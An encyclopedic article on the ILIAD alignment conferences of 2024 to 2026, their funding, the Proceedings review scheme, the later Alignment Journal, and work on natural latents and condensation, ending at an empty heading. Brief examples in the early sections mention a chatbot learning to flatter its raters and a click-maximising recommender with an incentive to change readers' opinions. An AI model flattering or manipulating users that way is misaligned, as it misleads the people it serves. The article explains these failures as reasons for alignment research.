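# The ILIAD theoretical AI alignment conferences of 2024 and 2025

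## The two conferences: aims, format, attendance and funding

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and collaborators organise the meetings at Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley, California. About 120 people attended the first, in August and September 2024. The second, ODYSSEY, took place from 25 to 29 August 2025, and the organisers announced a third, AENEID, for August 2026. The organisation behind the series is also called Iliad and is an umbrella body for applied mathematics in AI alignment.

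The name ILIAD is written in capitals but does not stand for anything. When a reader of the first announcement asked what the acronym meant, other readers made up meanings, such as "International League of Intelligent Agent Deconfusion".

### Why hold a conference on theory

Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They score a neural network's outputs and adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until the scores improve. The resulting system scores well but may not do what the developers intended. For example, a chatbot trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter the people who rate it. Many alignment researchers study such failures by experimenting on today's models, an approach called prosaic alignment. ILIAD is mainly for theorists, who expect fixes found by trial and error to fail in much more capable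 systems and want a theory of what such systems are before anyone builds them.

Much of their work first appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked online forums where researchers post arguments and proofs and others criticize them in the comments. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, traced much of the early research on alignment to these forums and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They wrote that far more alignment research now comes out of machine-learning conferences and company laboratories, but that it focuses heavily on near-term problems that can be tackled by experiment, and that academic journals are still poorly suited to abstract or long-term work. In their account, an early conference followed by a journal had helped both game theory and cybernetics develop, so ILIAD added peer-reviewed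 Proceedings too.

In *Announcing ILIAD*, the call for applications to the 2024 meeting, the organisers wrote that their purpose was to "build strong scientific foundations for AI alignment". They described the theme as "ecumenical" and the goal as "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment".

The phrase "True Names" comes from folklore, where knowing a thing's true name gives a person power over it. The researcher John Wentworth popularised the phrase in alignment circles in 2022. There it means a mathematical definition that still holds when someone optimises hard against it. Most definitions fail under that pressure. For example, exam results are a fair measure of learning until a school's budget depends on them and teachers start teaching to the exam.

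In 1949 Claude Shannon gave cryptography a definition of security that holds however fast or clever the codebreaker is. A cipher is perfectly secret if the coded message C gives no information about the original message M, that is, if P(M | C) = P(M) for every M and C. If an engineer instead counted a cipher as secure because its coded messages looked like gibberish, a clever codebreaker would sooner or later find a pattern the engineer had missed. Nobody has a definition as good as Shannon's for "agent", "goal" or "what the user wanted". The fear is that a powerful AI trained on a loose stand-in for one of these would find and exploit its flaws, as a codebreaker does with a weak cipher.

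Jesse Hoogland, who led one of the tracks in 2024, has argued that AI needs scientific foundations. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared AI today with steam power in the Industrial Revolution, when engineers needed a scientific understanding of their machines to prevent disasters. Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. If AI follows the same course, people could be using it long before they have a scientific understanding of it.

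The word "ecumenical" reflected the organisers' view that the schools of theory were closer together than they looked. Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher who wrote papers for both meetings, described a convergence of ideas in *Research Reflections* (2025). A commenter there, evidently one of the organisers, replied that ILIAD had begun from "a felt sense" that research directions have more in common than people usually assume.

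### The research programmes on the bill

The organisers announced five tracks for 2024. Four of them were for established research programmes, and each had its own lead. Wentworth led the remaining one, "How It All Fits Together", on where the field had come from and where it was going. (A few months later, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth would hold up the ILIAD crowd as an example to everyone else.)

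Hoogland's track was on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Researchers use it to study a neural network's loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the network's error against all its parameters. Training moves the network downhill on that surface. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different models, but in neural networks many settings compute exactly the same thing, so the lowest region of the surface is flat in some directions and may cross or fold over itself. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, gives this as a key reason why the classical theory so often fails to explain the success of modern networks.

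The central formula concerns a quantity called the free energy, F, which is lower for the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. With n training examples it is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the error per example of a solution and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is once one allows for the flat directions. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is just d/2. In a singular model it can be far smaller. Since the first term grows faster than the second, a learner with little data may favour a crude solution with a low λ, then jump to a more accurate and more complex one as the data pile up. Such jumps are phase transitions, and Lakkapragada looked for them in toy settings. The hope for alignment is that the geometry will give away something about what a network has learned. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, put the point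 in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research: qualitatively different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy, so the degeneracy is worth studying.

Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a framework for describing how a system stores and processes information, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for the future, that is, if P(future | first past) = P(future | second past). An observer who keeps track of the causal state can forget everything else about the past without predicting any worse. In a sequence that strictly alternates 0 and 1, only the last digit matters. Language models train by predicting the next piece of text, so one can ask whether they learn to track these states internally, and in what form.

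Hoogland works on singular learning theory at Timaeus, and Riechers works on computational mechanics at Simplex. Gietelink Oldenziel said that people often ask how the two agendas differ. He saw in both a "fundamental science" approach to alignment and a sophisticated mathematical framework inherited from a founder.

Agent foundations, under Daniel Hermann, is older and less tied to any particular machine. It draws on economics, decision theory, logic, game theory and the theory of rational belief to work out how agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire. A typical difficulty is that textbook decision theory puts the agent outside the world it is deciding about, with a full list of the ways that world might be, while a computer program sits inside its world. People can copy the program or read its code, and it is much too small to hold a model of everything around it.

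Tom Everitt's track took its name from Causal Incentives, a group of researchers who use causal models to understand what an agent has reason to do. They draw a diagram with one node for the agent's decision, one for whatever the agent maximises, and others for relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. For example, if designers train an article recommender to maximise clicks, the diagram has an arrow from the recommendations to the reader's opinions and another from those opinions to the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the reader's opinions. Designers can see this in the diagram before building the system and look for an objective that removes the path.

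*Announcing ILIAD2*, the call for the 2025 meeting, listed all four programmes again and added scalable oversight and safety by debate. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI whose work is too long or too difficult for its supervisors to check directly. Debate is one proposed solution, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Its designers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose, and theorists study the conditions under which that hope is justified. Both topics are closer to the usual work of AI companies than agent foundations is, so the advertised topics for ODYSSEY were somewhat broader than those for the 2024 conference.

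These topics come from announcements, and some may have been dropped before the events. At least one participant described the 2024 conference afterwards. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland described ILIAD as a conference on computational mechanics and agent foundations as well as singular learning theory, and counted it among the events through which Timaeus reaches other researchers.

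### Getting in, and what happened there

Prospective attendees had to apply by 30 June for the 2024 conference and by 1 June for ODYSSEY. One reader of the 2024 call asked whether to wait until they had a major new piece of work to show. They were told that the organisers planned to review applications after the deadline, but that waiting was not a good idea.

When Lorxus, a LessWrong user who did not get in, left a slightly hurt comment, someone who was evidently an organiser replied that "we get many more applications than we have spots" and that this meant tough choices. The reply did not include the number of applicants or the selection criteria. The only guidance on the conference's website, a copy of which survives in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, was that people interested in mathematical approaches to alignment should apply. The wiki's own summary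 is wrong: it expands ILIAD as "Interagency Leaders in AI and Defense" and describes a policy event. Because the organisers chose attendees from a larger pool, the common ground attendees reported may partly reflect that selection.

Tickets were free in both years, and people who needed help with travel or accommodation could ask for it. In 2024 Lighthaven had beds in shared rooms for 60% of the participants, or about 70 beds for 120 people. For 2025 the organisers added a warning that they might not be able to support everyone who asked.

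Both meetings were unconferences, where participants propose and lead the sessions instead of a committee choosing the talks months ahead. The organisers believed this to be "the best way to release the latent creative energies in everyone attending". They also admitted that "freedom can be scary", and for 2024 they promised plenty of organised sessions as well, with the tracks running as workshops. Participants could follow any number of tracks, or none. It is hard to know how much freedom they had in choosing session topics.

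The plan for ODYSSEY differed slightly in that the call promised "participant-led programming" and named no track leads, although the website later described the event as "multi-track". The organisers did decide in advance to invite authors to give featured talks if reviewers provisionally accepted their papers for the Proceedings. They referred applicants to the 2024 schedule for a better idea of what the rest of the week might include.

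### Who came, and how many

| | ILIAD, 2024 | ODYSSEY, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 August to 3 September | 25 to 29 August |
| Advertised length | Five days | Five days |
| Planned format | Unconference, with five tracks under named leads | Unconference, with featured talks by authors of provisionally accepted papers |
| Names announced | 11 speakers | 6 attendees in the call, 14 on the website |
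| Attendance, from the organisers | About 120 | "100+" |
| Proceedings | Nine workshop papers | Second issue, with submissions due 25 June 2025 |

The 2024 conference was advertised in the call as lasting five days, but its dates, 28 August to 3 September, span seven. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel gave the same dates when they described the conference the following April, so an error in the original call is probably not the explanation. The seven days may have included arrival and departure, or some less structured days around a five-day core. ODYSSEY ran from a Monday to a Friday, which matches its advertised length.

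The attendance figure for the first conference is more reliable than the one for ODYSSEY. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel gave the figure of about 120 after the first conference had taken place. The organisers expected "100+" people at ODYSSEY when they opened applications, and the website repeated that figure in the past tense after the event, apparently carried over from the advance publicity. Because "100+" could mean 101 people or 180, the two figures don't show whether the conference grew.

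The lists of names have a similar weakness, because they record only who had agreed to come. The speakers announced for 2024 were Murfet, Hoogland, Riechers, Everitt, Wentworth, Crutchfield, Adam Shai, Lucius Bushnaq, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Fernando Rosas. The list omits Hermann, who was due to lead a track. The 2025 call named Garrabrant and Crutchfield as confirmed attendees, but neither is among the 14 listed on the website. They may have dropped out, or the website's list may be incomplete.

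The lists are more useful as a guide to whom the organisers could attract. Eight of the 11 speakers from 2024 appear on at least one of the 2025 lists, so the series had a steady core. Everitt is not among the eight, though causal incentives remained a listed topic. The newcomers on the website had more varied backgrounds. They included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment; Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute; Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher; and Emmett Shear, who once ran the streaming company Twitch. Most people at either meeting were not on any list. Even in 2024, the announced speakers made up less than a tenth of attendees.

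### The money

Because tickets were free, the money for the venue, rooms and travel support had to come from elsewhere. For ODYSSEY, much of it came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. It made two grants for the conference, totalling $326,630, to Epistea, a non-profit in Prague.

The grants come to about $3,300 per person for 100 participants. This is a rough estimate of the cost, partly because 100 is the minimum attendance. With 120 participants the figure falls to about $2,700, and with 150 to under $2,200. The grants may not have covered the whole cost, since other donors may have contributed and some participants presumably paid their own fares. Some of the money may also have gone to the organisation's staff and administration. Still, a few thousand dollars per person is a plausible order of magnitude for five days at a residential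 venue in Berkeley with help for travel.

### AENEID

The organisers planned a larger meeting for 2026. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* gave the dates as 3 to 7 August, again at Lighthaven, and the expected attendance as 150 to 200, a quarter to two thirds more than in 2024. Tickets were again free, with support for those in need, and the format and list of topics were the same as for ODYSSEY. The announcement still described ILIAD as a "100+ person conference", which is another reason not to treat that phrase as a headcount for 2025.

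By then the conference was one of Iliad's several activities. The contact email address, a Gmail account in the first two years, was now at Iliad's own domain. In *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, the organisation scheduled a three-week introductory course in technical alignment at Lighthaven, starting right after the conference.

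## How the conference proceedings were reviewed and published

An academic journal's editor picks a few experts to read a manuscript closely and recommend for or against publication, which often takes months. If a researcher posts a new theorem on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead, anyone interested can respond within hours, but perhaps nobody will check the proof. In their April 2025 post *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, argued that alignment theory often missed out on the best criticism because journals served it so poorly.

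They also described how some academics and some alignment researchers had a low opinion of each other. The academics found alignment research sloppy and unsophisticated. They thought alignment researchers repeated existing work because they neglected earlier literature, avoided the strongest criticism, overestimated themselves and ignored valuable academic norms. The alignment researchers thought academics were unacceptably slow and too impressed by credentials. They also accused academics of taking small steps to avoid the hard problems, keeping quiet in public about misleading work, clinging to failed approaches and fixating on academia's trappings.

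Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw "substantial truth" in many of these complaints but thought they were often misdirected. They gave no examples, so the two lists are the organisers' impressions of the dispute. Some of the complaints reflect a single trade-off. Forum authors can publish in an afternoon because nobody requires them to write a literature review, and that requirement is part of why journals take months.

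### The first issue

The organisers published nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, although several people had warned them that proceedings were an enormous amount of work. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wrote that the wait was more than eight months, but their post is dated exactly eight months after the conference opened. They called the delay "silly" and thought it should be two months at most.

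The organisers had little experience of peer review. They assigned every submitter two random papers to review, so they didn't have to recruit reviewers. But the conference's topics ranged from the geometry of loss landscapes to decision theory, and people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it harder than expected to hold papers to a consistent standard, and random assignment probably made this harder. The work became onerous because the Proceedings were nobody's main priority.

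The organisers said they had received enough submissions, which had been their main uncertainty, and they judged the overall quality to be good. The nine published papers support the claim about submissions. Their judgment of quality is harder to assess, because they were evaluating their own project and didn't report how many papers they had turned down.

### Rules for the second issue

For the issue attached to ODYSSEY, the organisers treated researchers' time as the scarce resource in peer review. Authors could submit manuscripts in any format, and the editors would deal with formatting only after acceptance. Many journals require their own layout at submission, which wastes the author's time if the paper is rejected. Manuscripts would go online during review so that other researchers could read them early, as on a forum. These readers could also send the editor unsolicited reviews. This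 was one response to the poor matching of reviewers to papers in 2024, since people who volunteer to review a paper usually know or care about its subject. The editors would recruit other reviewers themselves and aim to finish within two months.

The discussion would be private. Reviewers would work anonymously on OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use, and would see one another's reports only after submitting their own. They could then debate them with the authors and the editor. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel expected people to be more honest and constructive this way, and wanted to spare authors the low-quality comments that forum posts attract.

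When review is confidential, readers learn that a paper was accepted but not what the reviewers thought of it. The organisers therefore planned to publish a reviewer abstract beside the author's own. One reviewer would write it, drawing on all the reviewers' reports, and the authors would have to accept it. It was meant to be the abstract that the reviewer would have liked to read before starting on the paper. Each reviewer could choose whether to sign it, so a reviewer could take public credit for good work, and a junior researcher who had criticised a senior one could stay anonymous.

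Google Scholar would index every accepted paper, so academics could find it where they normally search. Authors and reviewers had to release their work under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the words and figures with credit, because the organisers reasoned that public or charitable money would have paid for most of the research. The Proceedings were non-archival, so authors could publish the same paper elsewhere, before or afterwards, as long as they disclosed any earlier publication and did not submit to two places at once. An author who needed a conventional journal article for their career therefore risked little by trying an unproven venue.

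The organisers decided against hosting public comments because they had no resources to moderate them, though authors could post their papers on the forums if they wanted a discussion. A LessWrong user called plex argued that the Proceedings website should at least link to those threads. Riedel was open to this if each author could choose, but didn't want the editors to have to decide which online discussions were worth a reader's time.

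Another reader, Jonas Hallgren, asked whether the editors would consider a paper combining game theory with percolation theory (the mathematics of how connected clusters form in random networks), work on detecting agency in large social systems, or a taxonomy of the many definitions of "agent". Riedel welcomed all three. The editors would consider a topic if it was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better. This ruled out almost all interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because that field already had good journals. Riedel preferred an imperfect review to none, and added that reviewers could use their abstract to admit what they were unsure of. Accepting imperfect reviews is sensible for the occasional odd paper, but it risks repeating the mistake of 2024, when reviewers often lacked the relevant expertise.

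### What the reviewers earned

The organisers offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually excellent one, with the editor as judge, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. A negative review would earn as much as a positive one. A paper with one useful review, one excellent review and a reviewer abstract would therefore cost

$200 + $400 + $100 = $700.

The organisers described the Proceedings as small, at about 25 submissions. At $200 per review, two useful reviews of each submission would cost $10,000, not counting any reviewer abstracts. That is about 3% of Open Philanthropy's grants for ODYSSEY.

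Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, later put the actual cost at about $850 per paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. If every review earned either $200 or $400, the editors must have rated half of them excellent, a large share for a rate reserved for unusually good work. The $300 average may be a round estimate, though, because the editors still hadn't paid anyone in April 2026, more than seven months after the conference.

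### What the second issue delivered

The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer follow-up questions after the conference. Riedel and colleagues wondered whether to tie future payment to the whole conversation, since the ODYSSEY scheme had paid only for the reports and the abstract. They also recognized that the conference had given everyone a deadline, so the same pattern might have occurred without any payment.

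It is unclear how many papers ODYSSEY received, how many the editors accepted and how long the process took. The conference opened on 25 August, two months after the submission deadline of 25 June, and reviewers were still discussing papers after it ended. Some papers must therefore have missed the two-month target, unless they arrived late, which is possible because the deadline was soft. The organisers seem to have kept their promise to make submissions public, since the copy of the conference website in Longterm Wiki links to them on OpenReview.

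Riedel and colleagues were very pleased with the published reviewer abstracts. They had feared that reviewers and authors would quarrel over the wording, but very few did. They reprinted three examples, which give a fair idea of what the format can add.

One accompanies a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about very wide neural networks with random parameters. Each unit in such a network applies a simple function φ, called the activation function, to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when φ is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs, that is, when

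E[φ(z)] = 0 for z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, fails this test because its average is about 0.4. Subtracting that average makes it pass. The abstract gives the result but doesn't make clear to a newcomer how original it is. The anonymous reviewer called it "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. The reviewer also restated the accompanying conjecture more plainly: if a network has the rare property that no input gives an all-negative output, there should be a concise structural explanation of why.

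The second example concerns Aryeh Brill's model of how a network divides its limited capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which use more capacity but help with every task. In the model, general circuits appear abruptly once capacity passes a threshold. Rif A. Saurous, who signed the reviewer abstract, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are reasonable. Daniel Alexander Herrmann signed the third abstract, on a decision theory paper by Demski, and warned that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

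Someone deciding whether to read one of these papers would want to know such things, and authors have little reason to volunteer them. The reviewers didn't fully follow the editors' instructions, however, which were to describe specific deficiencies and avoid an overall assessment. The first reviewer called the result useful, and Herrmann said certain readers would benefit from reading carefully. Riedel and colleagues also chose these three examples to advertise the format, so the typical reviewer abstract may be less informative.

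### From proceedings to a journal

In 2025 the organisers said they might start an archival journal if the Proceedings went well. In March 2026 Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory, announced one. It is now called the Alignment Journal, and they are its managing editors.

*The Alignment Journal* (2026) lists the journal's fiscal sponsor as Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of the PIBBSS research fellowship. Iliad, another of that organisation's projects, helps with operations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with further money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research, Riedel's employer. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Murfet and Kosoy, both announced speakers at the 2024 conference, and professors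 at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist. This mix suits a project that began as an attempt to reconcile academics with forum researchers, but it doesn't guarantee that either group will submit its best work.

Riedel and colleagues chose a journal over another conference because they wanted to publish year-round and bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields. A conference can draw its reviewers from the people who submit papers, as ILIAD did in 2024, but that limits the available expertise. *Announcing ILIADIII* mentions neither proceedings nor a call for papers, so the journal may have replaced the Proceedings, though nobody has said so.

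The journal plans to keep the reviewer abstract, paid reviews, private discussion and the open licence, but the proposed payments are much higher. The starting proposal was $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. For a 20-page paper, the two schemes compare as follows.

| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Proposal for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $200 | $500 |
| Excellent review | $400 | $1,000 |
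| Speed bonus | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

A reviewer who wrote an excellent review, submitted it two weeks early and also wrote the abstract would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. Riedel and colleagues thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They warned that payment might crowd out the goodwill that peer review normally relies on, that editors might favour their friends, and that many government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. Those reviewers could have it donated to a charity, though the planners admitted this was a weaker incentive.

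Two of the ODYSSEY rules changed more fundamentally. The new journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. Academics give more weight to archival publications, but authors who are wary of a new venue now risk more by submitting to it. Authors can still submit a substantially extended version of a workshop or conference paper, including one from the Proceedings, but adding the missing proofs won't be enough to qualify.

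The other change concerns anonymity. At ODYSSEY, reviewers stayed anonymous unless they chose to sign their reviews. Under the journal's plan, the editors name the reviewers of an accepted paper except in unusual circumstances. Reviewers of a rejected paper remain anonymous, though its authors may publish the review discussion if they think it was unfair. Riedel and colleagues conceded that a reviewer could still block a good paper anonymously.

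The editors have also tightened the scope. In *The Alignment Journal*, they asked for claims that would still matter if one deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark, such as a theorem, a formal framework or a proof that some approach can't work. A paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. In 2025, Riedel had asked only that a few researchers find a paper significantly more useful than what already existed. A taxonomy like Hallgren's would now need "deep synthesis" to avoid rejection without review. Authors must also have posted their paper on a recognised preprint server, and the Alignment Forum isn't on the list.

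The editors intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, but they will hold people responsible for whatever they submit. Reviewers would have to disclose their AI use. The journal may also buy a report on each paper from a specialised AI service, at $30 to $50 per report, and would probably withhold it until the reviewers had submitted their own, so that the AI report didn't steer the discussion. Riedel and colleagues reported promising results from using language models to suggest reviewers, which looks fairly safe because an editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

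One reader feared that low-quality AI-written papers would swamp the journal and proposed that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers rejected the paper as slop. Riedel replied that *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its modest fees, had not been overrun. Its editors seemed to cope by rejecting bad papers before review. This precedent is encouraging, but *Quantum* serves an established academic field, while the Alignment Journal also wants papers from independent researchers, whose work may be harder for an editor to screen quickly.

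The editors were accepting papers by invitation only when they announced the editorial board. They planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but it is unclear whether they have.

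## Attendee reports of converging research on agents and concepts

Abram Demski's *Research Reflections*, written about two months after ODYSSEY, is the fullest account by an attendee. In a decade of work on AI safety, Demski had mostly seen colleagues start with what felt like a common project and then slowly diverge. Demski thought this happened because AI safety has no settled paradigm, so people judge their progress by their own taste, and their tastes eventually conflict. In 2025 the trend seemed to reverse.

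Demski dated the change to an agent foundations conference in the spring, before ODYSSEY, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Demski gave roughly the same talk there as for the past year, then discussed it excitedly with Scott Garrabrant. They had had similar conversations before, but this one changed what Demski worked on. Over the following weeks, while talking with Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and a colleague named TJ, Demski began to feel that they had all converged. The work of Sahil, another regular colleague, still seemed separate.

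ILIAD's contribution came later, mainly as two papers. Demski wrote one over the summer to develop the ideas from the talk with Garrabrant. Eisenstat wrote the other, on how to organise data into concepts, which made older work by John Wentworth seem urgent to Demski rather than just interesting. Demski also reported that the philosopher Steve Petersen was excited at the conference about uniting several theories of abstraction: Eisenstat's, Wentworth's, Petersen's own, and Daniel Dennett's account of "real patterns", in which a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a full list. Demski was not certain that this represented Petersen's view fairly.

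Credit is hard to divide between the two meetings because the same people organized both. Gietelink Oldenziel posted the call for the Carnegie Mellon conference too, and Iliad took applications for the 2026 conference there, which *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* described as a five-day meeting for about 35 people.

### Natural latents

Much of the supposed convergence concerns latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain what people observe. For example, a doctor who sees a fever and a rash may posit an infection. But two people can make identical predictions using different latent variables. If an AI's internal concepts need not correspond to human ones, it may be impossible to find "what the user wanted" among them. Eisenstat (2026) noted in *Concepts, information, and objectivity* that, in practice, neural networks do learn representations that partly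 match one another and human concepts, but researchers would like a theory of why.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that guarantee a translation. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies both of these:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The first condition means that X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ. The second means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Both conditions have approximate versions that allow small errors.

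Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first run has 700 heads, an observer should expect about 700 in the second, so the runs are not independent. But if the observer knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first run adds no information about the second. The bias therefore mediates between the runs. It is also redundant, because either run alone is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. Neither run determines it exactly, so the bias is only an approximate natural latent, and one has to round it.

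Variables that meet one condition and fail the other are easy to find. The full record of the first run mediates trivially, but nobody could reconstruct the exact order of its flips from the second run. Whether heads or tails came up more often is usually the same in both runs, so it is nearly redundant. But it doesn't distinguish a 60% bias from a 90% bias, so it leaves the runs dependent.

For that last case, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if every bias is equally likely to begin with, the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Their first theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the winner, or about 0.12 bits. In general, a mediator determines a redundant variable, up to the errors, because anything that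 can be read off both observations has to pass through whatever connects them.

The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them differently. Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of any mediating latent variable Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, the guarantee follows from the first theorem. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

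This is a neat argument, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into observations, and the division affects the error bound. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, the bound is poor if each roll counts as a separate observation and much better if the rolls form two blocks of 500. There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some feature that can be determined with certainty from either one, and are independent once that feature is known.

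### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people have many concepts, some general and some specific. Eisenstat's theory, condensation, covers how to divide information among them. It starts from a shortcoming of compression, which is that the shortest possible encoding of a diary may be a meaningless string that one has to decode in full to find out what happened on Tuesday. Condensation instead favors encodings that make particular questions easy to answer, a property that Demski (2026) called local relevance in *Condensation and relevance*.

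In the explainer *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compared the theory to running an information desk. The clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

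In the mathematical version, the answers are variables X₁ to Xₙ and each notebook is a latent variable Λ_S, where S is its set of tags. It must be possible to recover each answer from the notebooks with its tag. For a set of questions Q, the cost is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all notebooks whose tags include S and more),

with the sum running over every S that overlaps Q. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches the fluid mechanics notebook always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first can assume the contents of the second. The score can never be lower than H(X_Q), the information in the answers themselves. If it equals that minimum for every Q, the condensation is perfect.

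Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then either cat or dog if the topic is animals, or hammer or saw if it is tools. The topic carries one bit, and so does each choice of word within it, so specifying the first two words takes three bits.

| How the topic is filed | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
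|---|---|
| Inside each word's own notebook | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Once, with tags for all three words | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Once, with tags for words 2 and 3 only | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. The topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given it. The two theories therefore identify the same concept in this simple case.

Eisenstat's central result is the objectivity theorem. If two people each find a perfect condensation of the same data, then for any set of tags S, the notebooks whose tags include all of S contain the same information in both libraries. Individual notebooks may differ, because the two people may divide the material differently between general and specific notebooks. When the condensations are only nearly perfect, the theorem puts an upper limit on how much of one library a reader could not recover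 from the other.

Demski acknowledged that some data have no good condensation. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so no two share any information. Every notebook must therefore have one tag and hold one bit. A visitor who asks all three questions has to read three bits, although the third answer follows from the other two. Demski also pointed out that the theory does not account for computation, so a notebook that takes a century to decode scores the same as a readable one of the same length.

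### Where the authors differ, and where agents come in

Demski regarded condensation as a mathematical leap forward for Wentworth's programme, but noted that Eisenstat had philosophical disagreements with the programme. As Demski explained them, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather say that different minds have something in common, without supposing that one representation is right. Demski added that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this reluctance, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, up to relabelling. So far, then, the disagreement is about how to interpret the theorems.

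Demski's own ODYSSEY paper, which is about agents, treats a random variable as a partition, which sorts possible worlds into groups. For a die roll, "odd or even" sorts the six outcomes into two groups of three. Demski took this approach partly from Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which describe a set of possibilities through several partitions at once. For example, two coin flips have four outcomes. One partition sorts them by the first coin and another by the second, and choosing one group from each leaves exactly one outcome. Garrabrant uses factored sets to study which variables depend on which.

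The paper also distinguishes an agent's internal observations from its external ones, which Demski thought resembled a distinction between "plannables" and "observables" in another researcher's decision theory. Demski was surprised that it also drew on Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which pair an agent's options with the possible states of its environment, and on Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. Demski called the paper progress over the 2024 one but said it left much to be desired.

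Eisenstat's paper also uses an algebra of random variables, but it keeps their standard definition and studies the maps between them. Demski came to prefer that approach and wanted to rewrite the theory of agents in Eisenstat's terms. The rewrite was meant to give a single framework that could represent agents and also explain why one set of concepts is better than another. It might then be possible to work out when it makes sense to regard something as an agent.

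According to a footnote, Garrabrant later told Demski that he had meant the ideas from their spring conversation quite differently from how the paper developed them. So the two had partly different ideas in mind during the conversation that began the feeling of convergence. Demski remained interested in both versions.

### Whether later work bears it out

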